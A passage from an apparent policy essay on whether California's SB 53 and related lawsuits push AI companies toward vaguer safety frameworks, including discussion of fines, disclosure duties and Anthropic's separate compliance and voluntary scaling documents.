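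The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. The FTC also has little basis for a deception case against a company that carefully avoids making promises.

In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that there is a 25% chance things go "really, really badly". The non-profits argue that these remarks show the companies know they cannot control their systems. If the argument succeeds, other companies may conclude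 that it is safer not to discuss such risks.

### Will companies write vaguer rules?

The main objection to laws like SB 53 is that they reward vagueness. It depends on three premises:

1. The law fines a company only for breaking its own words.
2. Vague words are harder to break than precise ones.
3. Nothing else gives a company enough reason to be precise.

Under SB 53, a company can be in violation for breaking its own published rules, but also for withholding a risk summary, hiding an incident or making a misleading statement. The company still decides how strict its thresholds and tests are, and these matter most for safety. In Europe, a company can also be held responsible for a framework that is too weak, even if it follows that framework.

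Vague wording makes a rule harder to break when it gives the company discretion, but much less so when it is ambiguous. If a clause has two possible meanings, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a court could choose the one the company did not intend. A lawyer who wants to reduce the risk of a fine would therefore remove ambiguity and add discretion, making the rules clearer but committing the company to less.

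It is harder to tell whether companies have any other reason to write precise rules. A larger fine does more to deter violations, but it can also encourage companies to make their rules vaguer. Suppose company A stands to gain $20 million by launching ten days early. A $1 million fine would not stop it from cutting the test short, but is also too small to justify rewriting a rule that customers admire. If the fine were 3% of worldwide turnover, a company with $40 billion in sales would risk $1.2 billion, and its lawyers would go through every sentence looking for commitments to loosen. Laws with larger penalties therefore have a greater need to set minimum content for the rules. The EU has both large fines and minimum content, while California has a small fine and a list of topics the rules must cover.

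Publicity also gives some protection. A company that already had a precise framework when SB 53 took effect cannot quietly make it vaguer, because it must publish a justification for any material change. But a company can write a vague first framework without having to justify it. Looking evasive has done companies little harm so far. Mistral AI and Z.ai received failing or near-failing grades partly because they had no framework, and there is no sign that they lost many customers as a result.

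Not all of the early frameworks have become vaguer in response to the law. The one xAI wrote for California at the end of December 2025 kept quantitative thresholds, even though the company could be fined for crossing them. One example cannot show the law's effect over a decade, especially before California has collected a fine.

### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Supporters of the objection can take this as proof, because the company left its more ambitious aims out of the text it wrote for California. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone from the voluntary policy.

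The same facts support a kinder reading. A company that has to put every aspiration into an enforceable document will stop writing aspirations down. With two public documents, Anthropic can keep experimenting with rules for dangers the law does not yet cover. OpenAI's similar split in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's first complaint, is consistent with either explanation.

An outsider can partly test these readings by listing the promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. If they mostly concern extreme future risks that SB 53 does not cover, the separation looks like a way to experiment. If they are ordinary duties, such as how long a test must run or who must approve a release, it looks more like a way to avoid liability.

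The separation may also protect companies less than it appears to. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, in any document. It also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. A voluntary policy arguably fits that definition. If a court agreed, companies could be fined for breaking their voluntary policies too, which would give them a strong reason to make those policies less ambitious.
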